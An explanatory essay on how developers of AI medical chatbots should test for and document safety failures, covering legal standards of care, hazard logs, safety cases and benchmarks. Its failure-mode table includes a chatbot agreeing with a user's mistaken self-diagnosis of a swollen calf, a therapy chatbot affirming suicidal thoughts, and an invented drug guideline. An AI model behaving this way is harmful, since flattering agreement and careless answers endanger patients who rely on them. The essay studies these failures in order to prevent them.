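# Safety evidence for AI medical chatbots: what developers' "best efforts" should involve

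## What AI medical chatbots are and what "best efforts" can mean

A medical chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for health questions, whether its developer built it for medicine or for general use. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The company that offers the chatbot often gets this model from another firm, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and adds its own instructions, medical sources and filters. A general model that others build on in this way is called a foundation model.

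All AI medical chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, and nobody yet knows how to build one that never does. A developer therefore cannot honestly promise that its chatbot will always be correct, but it can promise to look hard for failures both before and after release. People often call this making "best efforts", a phrase from contract law. Other branches of law have their own standards of effort, and a developer can meet one standard while failing another.

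### Four kinds of product

Most people put their health questions to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. In a 2025 opinion piece, *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani calls these "everything chatbots" and argues that their breadth is a weakness because they answer when caution or refusal would be safer. She prefers systems with a limited scope and safeguards built around it. The difference between general and narrower systems has since shrunk. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work with hundreds of physicians who write test scenarios and scoring rules for the company's general models.

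A consumer health service is a chatbot that its developer presents to the public as a place for health matters, usually with access to the user's own data. OpenAI opened one to adults in the United States in July 2026, which can draw on hospital records and Apple Health. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* announced a similar service that combines health records with data from wearable devices, and Fortune (2026) dated its launch to March and named OpenAI and Anthropic as its rivals. In practice, such a service is hard to separate from a general-purpose chatbot, because an ordinary conversation can become a medical one, as when someone planning dinner mentions an allergy. OpenAI first tried its service as a separate space inside ChatGPT and found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, so safeguards that worked only inside that space would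 have missed most of them.

Assistants for clinicians answer questions from doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, typically with references to the medical literature. OpenEvidence is the best known, and the Miami Herald lists UpToDate, Doximity, Abridge and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians as competitors. With these tools, a trained clinician reads the answer before it reaches the patient. This protects patients, but less so when clinicians are working outside their own field, which is common.

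Other systems act. A triage system decides how urgently a person needs care and routes them accordingly, and a prescribing system issues prescriptions. Utah is the main American testing ground for AI that prescribes. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Nolla Health service whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, with physician review that loosens in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes two other new pilots in the state, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. State and federal rules do not strictly allow software to prescribe, but according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026), Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan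 to intervene.

The same wrong drug dose has different consequences in each of these products. A clinician may catch the error, but a patient using a general-purpose chatbot may not look it up. A prescribing system that has passed its supervised stage may send the dose to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it.

### How many people use them

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% did. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a March poll, with a slightly different question, in which 32% had done so in the past year. Use is highest among adults under 30, at 44%, compared with 17% among those 65 and over.

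The reasons people gave Pew for using chatbots for health matter more for safety than how many people do so. A quarter of all US adults use a chatbot to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use one to help decide whether to see a doctor. That 15% is about 40 million of the country's roughly 265 million adults, and more than four in ten of those who use chatbots for health. A chatbot's answer can lead these people to stay at home. Only 5% of health users called the information unhelpful, but this is weak evidence that the information is accurate, because people may be satisfied with a confident wrong answer.

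Companies' own counts are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in January, in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a weekly figure of more than 230 million in June, and the July announcement gave more than 300 million. Some of this 30% rise in five weeks may come from a change in definition, because OpenAI referred to "health and wellness questions" in June and "health-related questions" in July, without explaining how it counted them. Microsoft reports over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products.

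Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an outside check on the share of ChatGPT use that concerns health. It analysed 3.4 million conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. With a broader definition that included emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Of the panel, 49% had at least one conversation that touched on health. Health's share of conversations peaked at around five and six in the morning, when few doctors' offices are open.

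Among clinicians, growth has been faster still. A study published in JAMA in October 2026 followed the use of OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of questions; treatment and management were more common. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, but that matters less here because the study measured use and did not assess whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

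### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns the probabilities by training on an enormous body of text, then on examples and ratings that shift it towards answers people judge helpful. Suppose a user writes that her chest has felt tight since the morning, and that after the words "You should" the model gives a probability of 70% to "call", 25% to "see" and 5% to "rest" (the numbers are invented). Most people who send that message will get an answer that begins by telling them to call for help, but one in twenty will get an answer that begins by telling them to rest. The sentences that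 follow will tend to be consistent with that beginning, although a model can also correct itself midway. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Answers still vary at that setting because people word the same problem differently, earlier messages and connected records become part of the input, and the developer replaces the model with a newer one every few months.

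The basic procedure does not check whether a statement is true, so a model can produce a hallucination, a plausible claim that is false or that its sources do not support. Many products reduce this by first retrieving medical documents and having the model answer from them. A model can also answer the same question well one time and badly the next, which means it fails at some rate rather than every time. At the invented 5% rate above, a tester who asks the question ten times has a 60% chance of seeing ten good answers ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$) and may conclude that the problem does not exist.

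### Intended use and the medical device

Whether the strictest legal standards apply to a chatbot depends on its intended use, which is roughly what the developer says the product is for. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify. The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition that explicitly includes software and adds monitoring, prediction and prognosis to the medical purposes.

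Both definitions depend on a product's purpose and hardly at all on its abilities. Suppose two companies license the same foundation model, and one sells it as a writing aid while the other sells it as a tool that detects heart disease. Only the heart product would be a device, even if the writing aid gave identical answers about chest pain. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the device definition, and that Congress has excluded several kinds, including some decision support for professionals.

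A disclaimer alone does not settle a product's intended use. FDA regulations refer to the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the product, which the agency can infer from advertising, design and the circumstances of sale as well as the label. The wording of product announcements therefore matters legally. OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. Microsoft, in a passage quoted by Fortune, describes Copilot Health as a step towards "medical superintelligence" with the knowledge of a general physician and the depth of a specialist. That passage is about a future system, and it would be a stretch to read it as claiming that today's product diagnoses anything, but it could still raise legal questions about intended use.

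As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that composes text or images, according to the Congressional Research Service. The nearest case was RecovryAI's patient-facing application, which the agency gave "breakthrough" status in March. That status speeds up a review but is not an approval. So the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people consult each week have no device authorisation, and their developers' obligations come mainly from the more general standards of contract and negligence law.

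### Standards of effort that law already contains

A party that promises best efforts in a contract must try hard, but it keeps its promise even if it tries hard and fails. Courts decide how much effort is enough, and they have set the level fairly high. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales volume high. It then cut the brand's marketing to protect its own profit. A US appeals court found a breach because the brewer could not put its own profit above everything else, though it did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine. English courts, which use the term "best endeavours", took a similar approach in *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980). IBM had promised its best endeavours to obtain planning permission for a site, but stopped when its application was refused. The Court of Appeal held that the promise required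 IBM to appeal against the refusal.

Applied to chatbots, those two cases would count against a developer that ran one round of tests, found that its chatbot missed emergencies, and released it anyway because another round would delay the launch. A hospital that negotiated a best-efforts clause with its supplier can enforce it, but a patient usually cannot, because the patient is not a party to the contract. The terms consumers accept when they sign up for a chatbot tend to promise much less.

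Negligence law protects people who have no such contract. It requires reasonable care towards anyone whom one's actions could foreseeably injure. It also judges conduct, based on what the defendant knew or ought to have known at the time. The outcome matters only because a person cannot sue without an injury and proof that carelessness caused it. A careless developer can therefore escape liability if nobody is injured, and a careful one should, in principle, owe nothing even if its chatbot harms somebody.

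Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the American east coast. Neither had a working radio to receive weather reports, and few tug owners then supplied one. The court still held the owner liable, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, if a developer of medical chatbots skipped a cheap and obvious test, it would be a poor defence that every other developer had skipped it too.

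US device law focuses on the product more than on the developer's effort. Its central standard is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, safety requires valid scientific evidence that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended and with adequate warnings. Effectiveness means that a significant portion of the target population gets clinically significant results. A developer's effort, however great, cannot make up for evidence that the device does more harm than good. The FDA has to predict these results before most patients have used the device, and words such as "reasonable" and "probable" allow for some patients being harmed. Developers also have duties of conduct, such as running a quality management system and reporting adverse events. Most AI devices so far have come to market by a shorter route,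 in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The EU rule covers both the result and the choices behind it. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. An assessor has to look at the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and at the manufacturer's choices, since the manufacturer must show that no further reduction was available. For the lowest-risk class of device, the manufacturer makes that judgement itself. The regulation also requires manufacturers to put safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally information for the user, such as a line under the chat box that tells people to consult a doctor.

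The limit in the EU rule comes up constantly with chatbots. A developer could eliminate nearly all dangerous advice with a filter that answers every question about symptoms with "see a doctor", but the chatbot would then be almost useless to someone who wants to know whether a mild cold can wait until Monday. The rule does not require that filter. It does seem to require any measure that lowers risk without reducing the benefit. The text contains nothing about the cost of such measures, although cost is central to the best-known account of reasonable care.

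### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), came before Judge Learned Hand, who had also written the decision about the tugs without radios. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard, he put the question as algebra. Let $P$ be the probability of the accident, $L$ the size of the loss and $B$ the burden of the precaution. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

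$$B < P \times L.$$

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the part of the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot holds 50 million conversations, one in a million leads to a serious harm, and each harm counts as a loss of $1 million. The expected harm is then 50 cases, or $50 million. A $2 million test programme would find and fix enough faults to prevent a tenth of that harm, which is five cases, or $5 million. Under Hand's test, a developer that skipped the programme to save the $2 million would be negligent, because the programme costs less than the loss it would prevent. The relevant comparison is with the $5 million of preventable harm, not the full $50 million.

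The answer is sensitive to the inputs:

| Invented case | Harm prevented | Cost | Due under the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Only 5 million conversations | $0.5 million | $2 million | No |
| One harm per 10 million conversations | $0.5 million | $2 million | No |
| Each harm valued at $13 million | $65 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A second programme that prevents a tenth of the remaining $45 million | $4.5 million | $6 million | No |

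With the other numbers fixed, the programme breaks even at 20 million conversations. The duty grows with the audience, and audiences are now very large. Microsoft's reported 50 million health questions a day would match the example's whole volume in about a day, if each question counts as a conversation. By the same arithmetic, a small company that releases an equally dangerous chatbot to fewer people seems to have no duty to run the programme, which is uncomfortable. But the small company would usually still have a duty to run some cheaper test, perhaps with a few hundred cases that others have already written. The relevant volume also includes everything the product will handle before its next serious test, not just its first month.

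The value of $13 million is close to what the US Department of Transportation uses for a prevented death, and the formula's result depends heavily on this number, which many people would rather not write down. Critics of the formula object that the developer saves the cost of the precaution while a stranger bears the injury, so adding the two up as if they fell on one person leaves out something that matters morally. American judges rarely ask juries to apply the formula and instead tell them to consider what a reasonable person would do, although much of the case law weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it.

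Hand's test is also hard to apply to chatbots in practice, because nobody knows $P$ before testing. A developer that has not looked for missed emergencies cannot say whether they occur once in a thousand conversations or once in ten million, and so cannot show that a precaution was too burdensome. A developer therefore has to do some testing to find out which other precautions are required. $B$ should also include burdens other than money, such as those on patients and hospitals when a safeguard sends thousands of healthy people to emergency departments.

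In the table's last row, a second programme costs $6 million and prevents $4.5 million of harm. Hand's test does not require it, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. But if the chatbot would be just as useful with the programme, the manufacturer has no obvious ground under the EU rule for leaving it out.

### Why known failures raise the duty

Reasonable care covers harm that a sensible person in the developer's position would have foreseen, even if the exact course of events was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that Post Office workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns from an unattended paraffin lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. Likewise, reasonable care requires a developer to guard against the general kinds of wrong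 advice it should expect, even if it cannot predict a particular patient's question.

The general kinds of hazardous output from medical chatbots are now well documented. Ruani wrote in 2025 that such outputs are "not anomalous but anticipated". In one of her examples, a man asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride (table salt), and it suggested sodium bromide. Weeks later he was in hospital with bromism, a form of poisoning. His clinicians repeated the query and got bromide again, with no warning about toxicity. Before that case became public, a developer could say with some justification that nobody would have thought to test for it. Now the risk is no longer speculative and anyone can add the question to a test set in a minute, so both sides of Hand's inequality have changed.

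OpenAI tells people that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should verify important information. This is sound advice, and some users will follow it, but it also shows that OpenAI knew about the risk of errors. Usage data also weaken the claim that a chatbot was never meant for diagnosis. A national survey found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to explain their symptoms, so developers can foresee that use, whatever their terms of service say. EU law requires device manufacturers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of the intended use.

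Foreseeability is a limited guide because a system that will discuss anything can go wrong in countless ways, and after an injury almost any of them seems foreseeable. If foreseeability alone created a duty, the only safe course would be to release no chatbots, even those that help far more people than they hurt. Courts and regulators therefore have to weigh foreseeability together with the likelihood of the harm and the burden of preventing it.

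If knowing about a failure raises a developer's duty, the developer might limit its testing to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit. Negligence law has long addressed this problem by holding people to what they should have known as well as what they did know. A developer that never looked for emergencies its chatbot missed is therefore in no better position than one that found them and did nothing, provided that a reasonable search would have found them.

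## Identifying failure modes and arguing that they are controlled

Developers need to show others which failures they found and what they did about them. Safety engineers do this with a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log is a table of situations in which the product could contribute to harm. It lists the cause of each situation, the severity and likelihood of the harm, the safeguards, and the evidence that they work. The safety case is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outsiders can check a specific claim, such as "the chatbot asks about breathlessness before it suggests heartburn", much more easily than "we tested the chatbot thoroughly".

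### The main failure modes

The table lists the failures that any developer of a medical chatbot should expect. The under-triage and crisis examples come from earlier literature, via *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a University of York thesis. The other examples are invented.

| Failure mode | Clinical example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A doctor asks whether a patient should stop a blood thinner before dental work, and the chatbot cites a guideline that does not exist. |
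| Omission | A man on warfarin asks how much ibuprofen to take. The chatbot gives the usual dose correctly and leaves out the risk of bleeding. |
| Under-triage | A woman says that her husband is losing consciousness. The agent asks for his name and looks up his contact details. |
| Over-triage | The chatbot sends a healthy adult with a two-day cold to an emergency department. |
| Failing to ask for missing facts | A woman asks what to take for back pain, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen without asking whether she is pregnant. |
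| Agreeing with a mistaken user | A man says that his calf, swollen after a long flight, must be a pulled muscle. The chatbot agrees, although a blood clot can look the same. |
| Advice that drifts over a long conversation | Over 40 messages about dieting, the chatbot's calorie targets sink to a level that it would have refused to suggest at the start. |
| Mishandled crisis | A user tells a therapy chatbot about wanting to die, and it replies that "all these thoughts are great to work on". |
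| Worse answers for some groups | The chatbot tells a user with dark skin to watch a wound for redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. |
| Use beyond the intended purpose | A parent asks a chatbot meant for adults about a newborn with a fever. It advises rest and fluids, but a fever at that age needs urgent care. |

The categories overlap, and the case of the man with the swollen calf also involves under-triage. Recording them separately is still useful because the remedies differ. Better medical sources may reduce hallucination, but they don't fix a chatbot that never asks about pregnancy. Omissions are especially easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer can be true.

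A failure mode is one link in a chain that runs from a defect to an injury. For example, one of Aftab's prototypes was an agent that calculated insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. Its training data contained no weights in pounds (the fault), so it could read a weight in pounds as kilograms (the failure) and display an insulin dose about 2.2 times too high (the hazard). Harm follows only if the patient injects that dose. The developer can break this chain by having the agent ask for the weight in kilograms, which makes the failure less likely, or repeat the weight back to the patient before calculating, which gives her a chance to catch the error.

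### The York method and the Hinata case

Aftab's method produces a hazard log and a safety case in a fixed order. Its main test was on "Hinata" (a pseudonym), a voice agent that several NHS trusts already use to telephone patients after cataract surgery, in place of routine calls by nurses or optometrists. Hinata asks about five symptoms (significant redness, severe pain, visual disturbances, new floaters and flashing lights) and then decides whether the patient needs to return to hospital for a review. Software turns the patient's speech into text, a classifier assigns the text to one of a fixed list of meanings (called intents), and a dialogue manager chooses the next step.

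The analyst begins with a taxonomy of failures, so that people who find the same problem will classify it the same way. Aftab's taxonomy has four branches, borrowed from a model used in aviation safety: software, hardware, environment and people. The software branch follows the system's steps in order, from recognising speech to understanding it, deciding what to do and replying. The taxonomy also traces failures to causes in the training data or the model. For instance, training data usually contains more ordinary complaints than rare, dangerous ones, which pushes a classifier towards the ordinary explanation.

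The next step is hazard analysis, in which the analyst draws a diagram of the system's information flows and applies the same few guidewords to each one. Aftab used SHARD, which descends from a method for analysing chemical plants. Its guidewords are omission (the information never arrives), commission (it arrives when it should not), early, late, and value (it arrives on time but is wrong). Applying "omission" to Hinata revealed a symptom field that stayed empty, so the automatic decision was based on incomplete information. Applying "early" revealed a human supervisor who entered a judgement before the call summary was ready.

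Most of the dangerous deviations began in the component that interprets what patients say. However, two of the four failure modes in the final list came from the human supervisor, who could delay a referral or override the AI with a wrong or premature entry. Aftab's original taxonomy had no category for failures by human reviewers, and the thesis added one. The systematic search found hazards in human review itself, which matters because developers often present that review as the safeguard that makes everything else acceptable.

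Aftab then scored the hazards in workshops with Hinata's developers and clinicians. They rated severity by the worst plausible outcome. For a missed referral, this was permanent loss of vision, for example from a detached retina, and for an unnecessary referral, it was an anxious patient and a wasted appointment. An NHS matrix combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 1 to 5.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Level in the NHS matrix |
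|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to refer a patient who needs it | Low | Major | 3, undesirable |
| Unnecessary referral | Low | Minor | 1, acceptable |
| Late referral | Low | Major | 3, undesirable |
| Mistaken identity | Low | Major | 3, undesirable |

These scores are somewhat suspect. Aftab multiplied category numbers to get 8 for missed referrals and 4 for unnecessary ones, whereas the matrix in the thesis gives 3 and 1. The verdicts are the same either way, but the mismatch shows that the numbers label ordered categories rather than measure quantities.

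A bigger problem is that the workshops rated likelihood as "low" on the assumption that Hinata's safeguards work, although the thesis elsewhere describes its ratings as applying before any controls. A reader therefore cannot tell how dangerous Hinata would be on a day when its reviewers were overloaded. If the likelihood without safeguards were "high", the risk level for missed referrals would rise to 4, and the matrix makes risk reduction mandatory at that level. A good hazard log gives scores both before and after safeguards.

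Each hazard then leads to safety requirements at three levels. Hinata as a whole must let patients confirm or correct its interpretation of what they said, and must fall back to a safer path when the classifier's confidence is low. The classifier must recognise at least 90% of the statements that report a critical symptom. The training data must contain at least 20 different phrasings for each symptom. Stakeholders used internal statistics to agree on the 90% threshold, but a classifier that only just meets it would miss 100 of every 1,000 patients who mention a critical symptom.

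Hinata's other safeguards have to catch those 100. It reads a summary back to the patient, and two reviewers check calls where the system is uncertain, as well as a routine sample. If the classifier is wrong but confident, reviewers will see the call only if it is in the sample. Otherwise, catching the mistake depends largely on a patient recovering from eye surgery noticing it when the summary is read over the telephone.

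The last document is the safety case, which Aftab drew in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram for such arguments. The top box contains the claim that Hinata is acceptably safe for follow-up calls within a defined clinical pathway. The four claims below it each address one hazard. The claim about missed referrals divides into claims about recognition, understanding, decisions and replies, and the branches end in evidence such as test reports. A reader can trace any claim down to its evidence, or discover that there is none. In the safety case for the insulin prototype, Aftab marked one claim as undeveloped because nothing yet protected patients when the agent was "confidently wrong". Marking that gap helps a reviewer, and a developer writing for marketing purposes would probably have left it out.

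### What the people behind Hinata thought

Aftab interviewed Hinata's chief technology officer, a medical director and another clinical stakeholder about the results. All three accepted the list of hazards as realistic. The technology officer said that even an answer with more than 95% confidence is "not guaranteed", that a good spread of training data is probably the most fundamental part of safety, and that a human in the loop is the "ultimate fallback". The medical director wanted rules for a safe fallback whenever the AI might have misunderstood, and valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that helps a hospital board be sure it has reduced the risks as far as it can.

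These interviews are modest evidence. They show that people who know the system found the analysis believable and useful. But the three interviewees already worked with Hinata or its clinical pathway, the two sessions lasted about 40 and 30 minutes, and no patients took part, as Aftab acknowledges. A patient would also want to know whether Hinata missed fewer complications as a result of the analysis, which the study did not measure.

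### What carries over to open-ended language models

Aftab designed the method for systems like Hinata and warns that the taxonomy may not fully cover language models, but much of the method still applies to them. The hazards are nearly the same, since a patient with a detaching retina is in equal danger whichever type of software fails to refer her. The scoring, the link from each hazard to a requirement, and the layout of the safety case do not depend on the technology. An analyst can also apply the guidewords to the flows in a modern chatbot, which run from the user's message and health records to a search for sources, then to the model, a filter and the screen.

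Applying the guidewords to a language model turns up far more failure modes. Aftab marked "commission" as not applicable to Hinata's replies, which makes sense for a system that fills in templates. A language model can add an invented drug interaction, an unrequested diagnosis or a reassuring remark to any answer. Analysts can't list every sentence it might produce, so they have to log types of wrong content and sample its answers to find out how common each type is.

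The requirements for the classifier and its data are the hardest to apply to an open-ended chatbot. Hinata has a short list of intents, so a tester can count how many critical ones it recognises. An open-ended chatbot has no such list, so the developer has to replace the 90% target with something like a maximum rate of missed emergencies across a varied set of cases. A company that builds on another firm's foundation model usually cannot inspect the training data, let alone ensure it includes 20 ways of describing flashing lights. The developer also can't divide the argument by component, because a single model interprets the message, decides what to do and writes the reply.

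*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems for generative AI as a whole. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers specify what a system does and then build it, whereas developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers have to argue by comparison, for example that the system is "no worse than the service it replaces". The model's supplier may also change it without telling the company whose safety case depends on it. A chatbot developer can partly control this last problem by requiring a fixed model version in its contract and repeating its tests before accepting a new one.

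### ISO 14971 and DCB0129

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. According to *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler et al., 2026), the standard requires manufacturers to identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and evaluate the risks, choose and verify controls, assess the residual risk, and use what they learn during and after production. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so manufacturers have to set their own criteria and justify them.

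The standard and the EU regulation rank controls in the same order: safer design, then protective measures, then information such as warnings and training. A safer chatbot design might exclude insulin dosing from its functions. A protective measure might be a separate program that checks each draft answer for a missed emergency. Warnings come last because they work only if users read, believe and act on them. Manufacturers must also check whether a control creates new risks, as a filter does when it blocks good advice along with bad.

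DCB0129 is an NHS standard for makers of health IT systems in England, and its companion, DCB0160, covers the organisations that use them. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a company may have to meet both DCB0129 and ISO 14971. DCB0129 is narrower in that it covers only risks to patients, but it requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer and to give its safety case report to the hospital or practice that will use the product. The report must identify any controls the manufacturer leaves to the customer, such as having a nurse review uncertain calls. ISO 14971, by contrast, lets the manufacturer keep its risk file private if it discloses the residual risks.

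DCB0129 has gaps when applied to chatbots. It does not cover stand-alone medical device software outside a health IT system. Although the NHS describes the standard as mandatory, health bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" it, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026). Recent changes in the law would let a revised version require both health bodies and IT suppliers to comply. NHS England also concedes that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and participants consistently found the means of enforcing them insufficient. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to a notice from SCSC, a British club for safety engineers.

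### A worked entry: chest pain treated as indigestion

Heart attacks can feel like indigestion, and many people would rather believe that indigestion is all they have. A hazard log for a consumer chatbot should therefore contain an entry like the following invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A user who is having a heart attack stays at home because the chatbot explains the pain as indigestion |
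| Failure modes | Under-triage; failing to ask for missing facts; agreeing with a mistaken user |
| Causes | The user writes "heartburn"; training favours the common explanation; the retrieved article covers only acid reflux |
| Harm | Late treatment, permanent heart damage, death |
| Score before controls | Medium likelihood, catastrophic severity: level 4 |
| Safer design | The chatbot asks about breathlessness, sweating and pain in the arm or jaw before it offers any harmless explanation |
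| Protective measure | A separate program checks the draft answer and substitutes emergency advice if warning signs are present |
| Information | The answer states which symptoms mean that the user should call an ambulance |
| Requirement | The chatbot misses fewer than 0.5% of heart attacks in realistic conversations |
| Evidence | Test results on the released version, including vague and untypical descriptions; a clinician's review of the test cases; logs showing that the separate program runs on every answer |
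| Score after controls | Very low likelihood, catastrophic severity: level 3 |
| Reopen when | The foundation model changes, or someone reports a missed case |

To decide whether 0.5% is strict enough, the developer needs to estimate how much harm would remain. Guidance that accompanies ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into two parts,

$$P = P_1 \times P_2,$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and $P_2$ is the probability that it then causes harm. Suppose that 200,000 conversations a year concern this type of pain and that 2,000 of those users are having a heart attack. Without controls, the chatbot reassures 5% of the 2,000, which creates 100 hazardous situations, and one in ten of those leads to serious harm from the delay. That makes 10 serious harms a year. If the controls cut the 5% to 0.5%, the expected number falls to one.

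At a rate of one serious harm in 200,000 conversations, the developer should expect about one a year, even though that likelihood sounds "very low". Words such as "low" don't show how many people are exposed, so the log should define them in numbers. Even at very low likelihood, a catastrophic hazard stays at level 3 in the matrix, which is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. The developer therefore has to explain why it did not reduce the risk further.

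The requirement also determines how much testing the developer needs to do. Finding no misses in 50 cases is very weak evidence that the true miss rate is below a 0.5% limit. To be 95% confident of that, the developer needs about 600 independent cases without a miss ($0.995^{600} \approx 0.05$), and the cases must resemble what real users write.

The log should also have a separate entry for over-triage caused by the controls. If the new questions send one in ten of the 198,000 users without a heart attack to an emergency department, they cause 19,800 unnecessary visits a year.

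A developer could reasonably start by asking a language model to draft the whole log. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on such uses and found that models quickly produce useful candidate entries. But studies that relied on prompts alone reported that the models missed rare hazards and wrote generic or duplicate entries. Rare hazards are often the ones that kill people, so experts still have to search for them and check each entry against evidence about the actual product.

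### Safety cases written to reassure

The company that wants to release the product usually writes the safety case, and it knows the conclusion before it begins, which can lead it to miss serious risks. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A careful analysis would have found the fire risk. A chatbot developer could easily make the same mistake by pointing to millions of conversations without a known death, when it has no means of learning about most deaths.

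Defenders of safety cases reply that someone has to attack each case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard review in four stages. Reviewers work out what the argument is, check that it is well formed, check that it says enough to be judged, and finally try to defeat it by rebutting or undercutting it. A rebutting attack offers evidence that a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the released chatbot told a man with crushing chest pain to take an antacid. An undercutting attack accepts the evidence but argues that it doesn't support the claim. For instance, all 600 test cases might use the words "chest pain", while real patients write about "a burning feeling" or "pressure".

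Reviews often fall short of this. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, and that reviewers who must find the argument in so much text may end up commenting on its presentation instead. Reviewers also tend to know much less about the system than its developers. In the paper's experiments, language models helped find weaknesses but sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to use. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and current ones may well do better.

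Developers should also argue separately that their evidence can be trusted. Their main argument might be that the chatbot missed no heart attacks in 600 cases. In the confidence argument, they have to explain why anyone should trust that result, including who wrote the cases, whether the developer had already used them to improve the chatbot, and whether the tested version is the one released. Aftab's safety case for Hinata includes a separate confidence argument, but it is thin. For example, it supports the completeness of the symptom list with a brief reference to the literature and to clinicians' input.

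A developer can also write a confidence argument to reassure people, so the reply works only if independent reviewers can see the evidence. An NHS hospital that buys a system covered by DCB0129 has a right to the safety case report and can hire someone to look for flaws in it, but a member of the public who asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain has no such right. If the chatbot is neither a medical device nor part of an NHS system, neither standard applies. Unless a court or regulator orders otherwise, the developer then decides whether to write a safety case and whether anyone outside the company reads it.

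## Testing on written cases before release

Developers usually start with written cases to test whether a chatbot meets a limit, such as the 0.5% limit on missed heart attacks in the chest pain entry. Written cases are cheap, put no patient at risk, and can be rerun on every new version. A benchmark is a fixed set of such cases with a scoring method.

### Building a medical benchmark

Developers first need test cases. Exam questions are the easiest to collect, but they supply all the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers, which patients don't. For more realistic cases, developers can use real consultations with details changed to protect privacy, or have a model write conversations based on physicians' descriptions of typical situations. The source of the cases limits what a score shows. For example, a high score on questions from doctors is weak evidence about how a chatbot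 would handle a message from a frightened parent.

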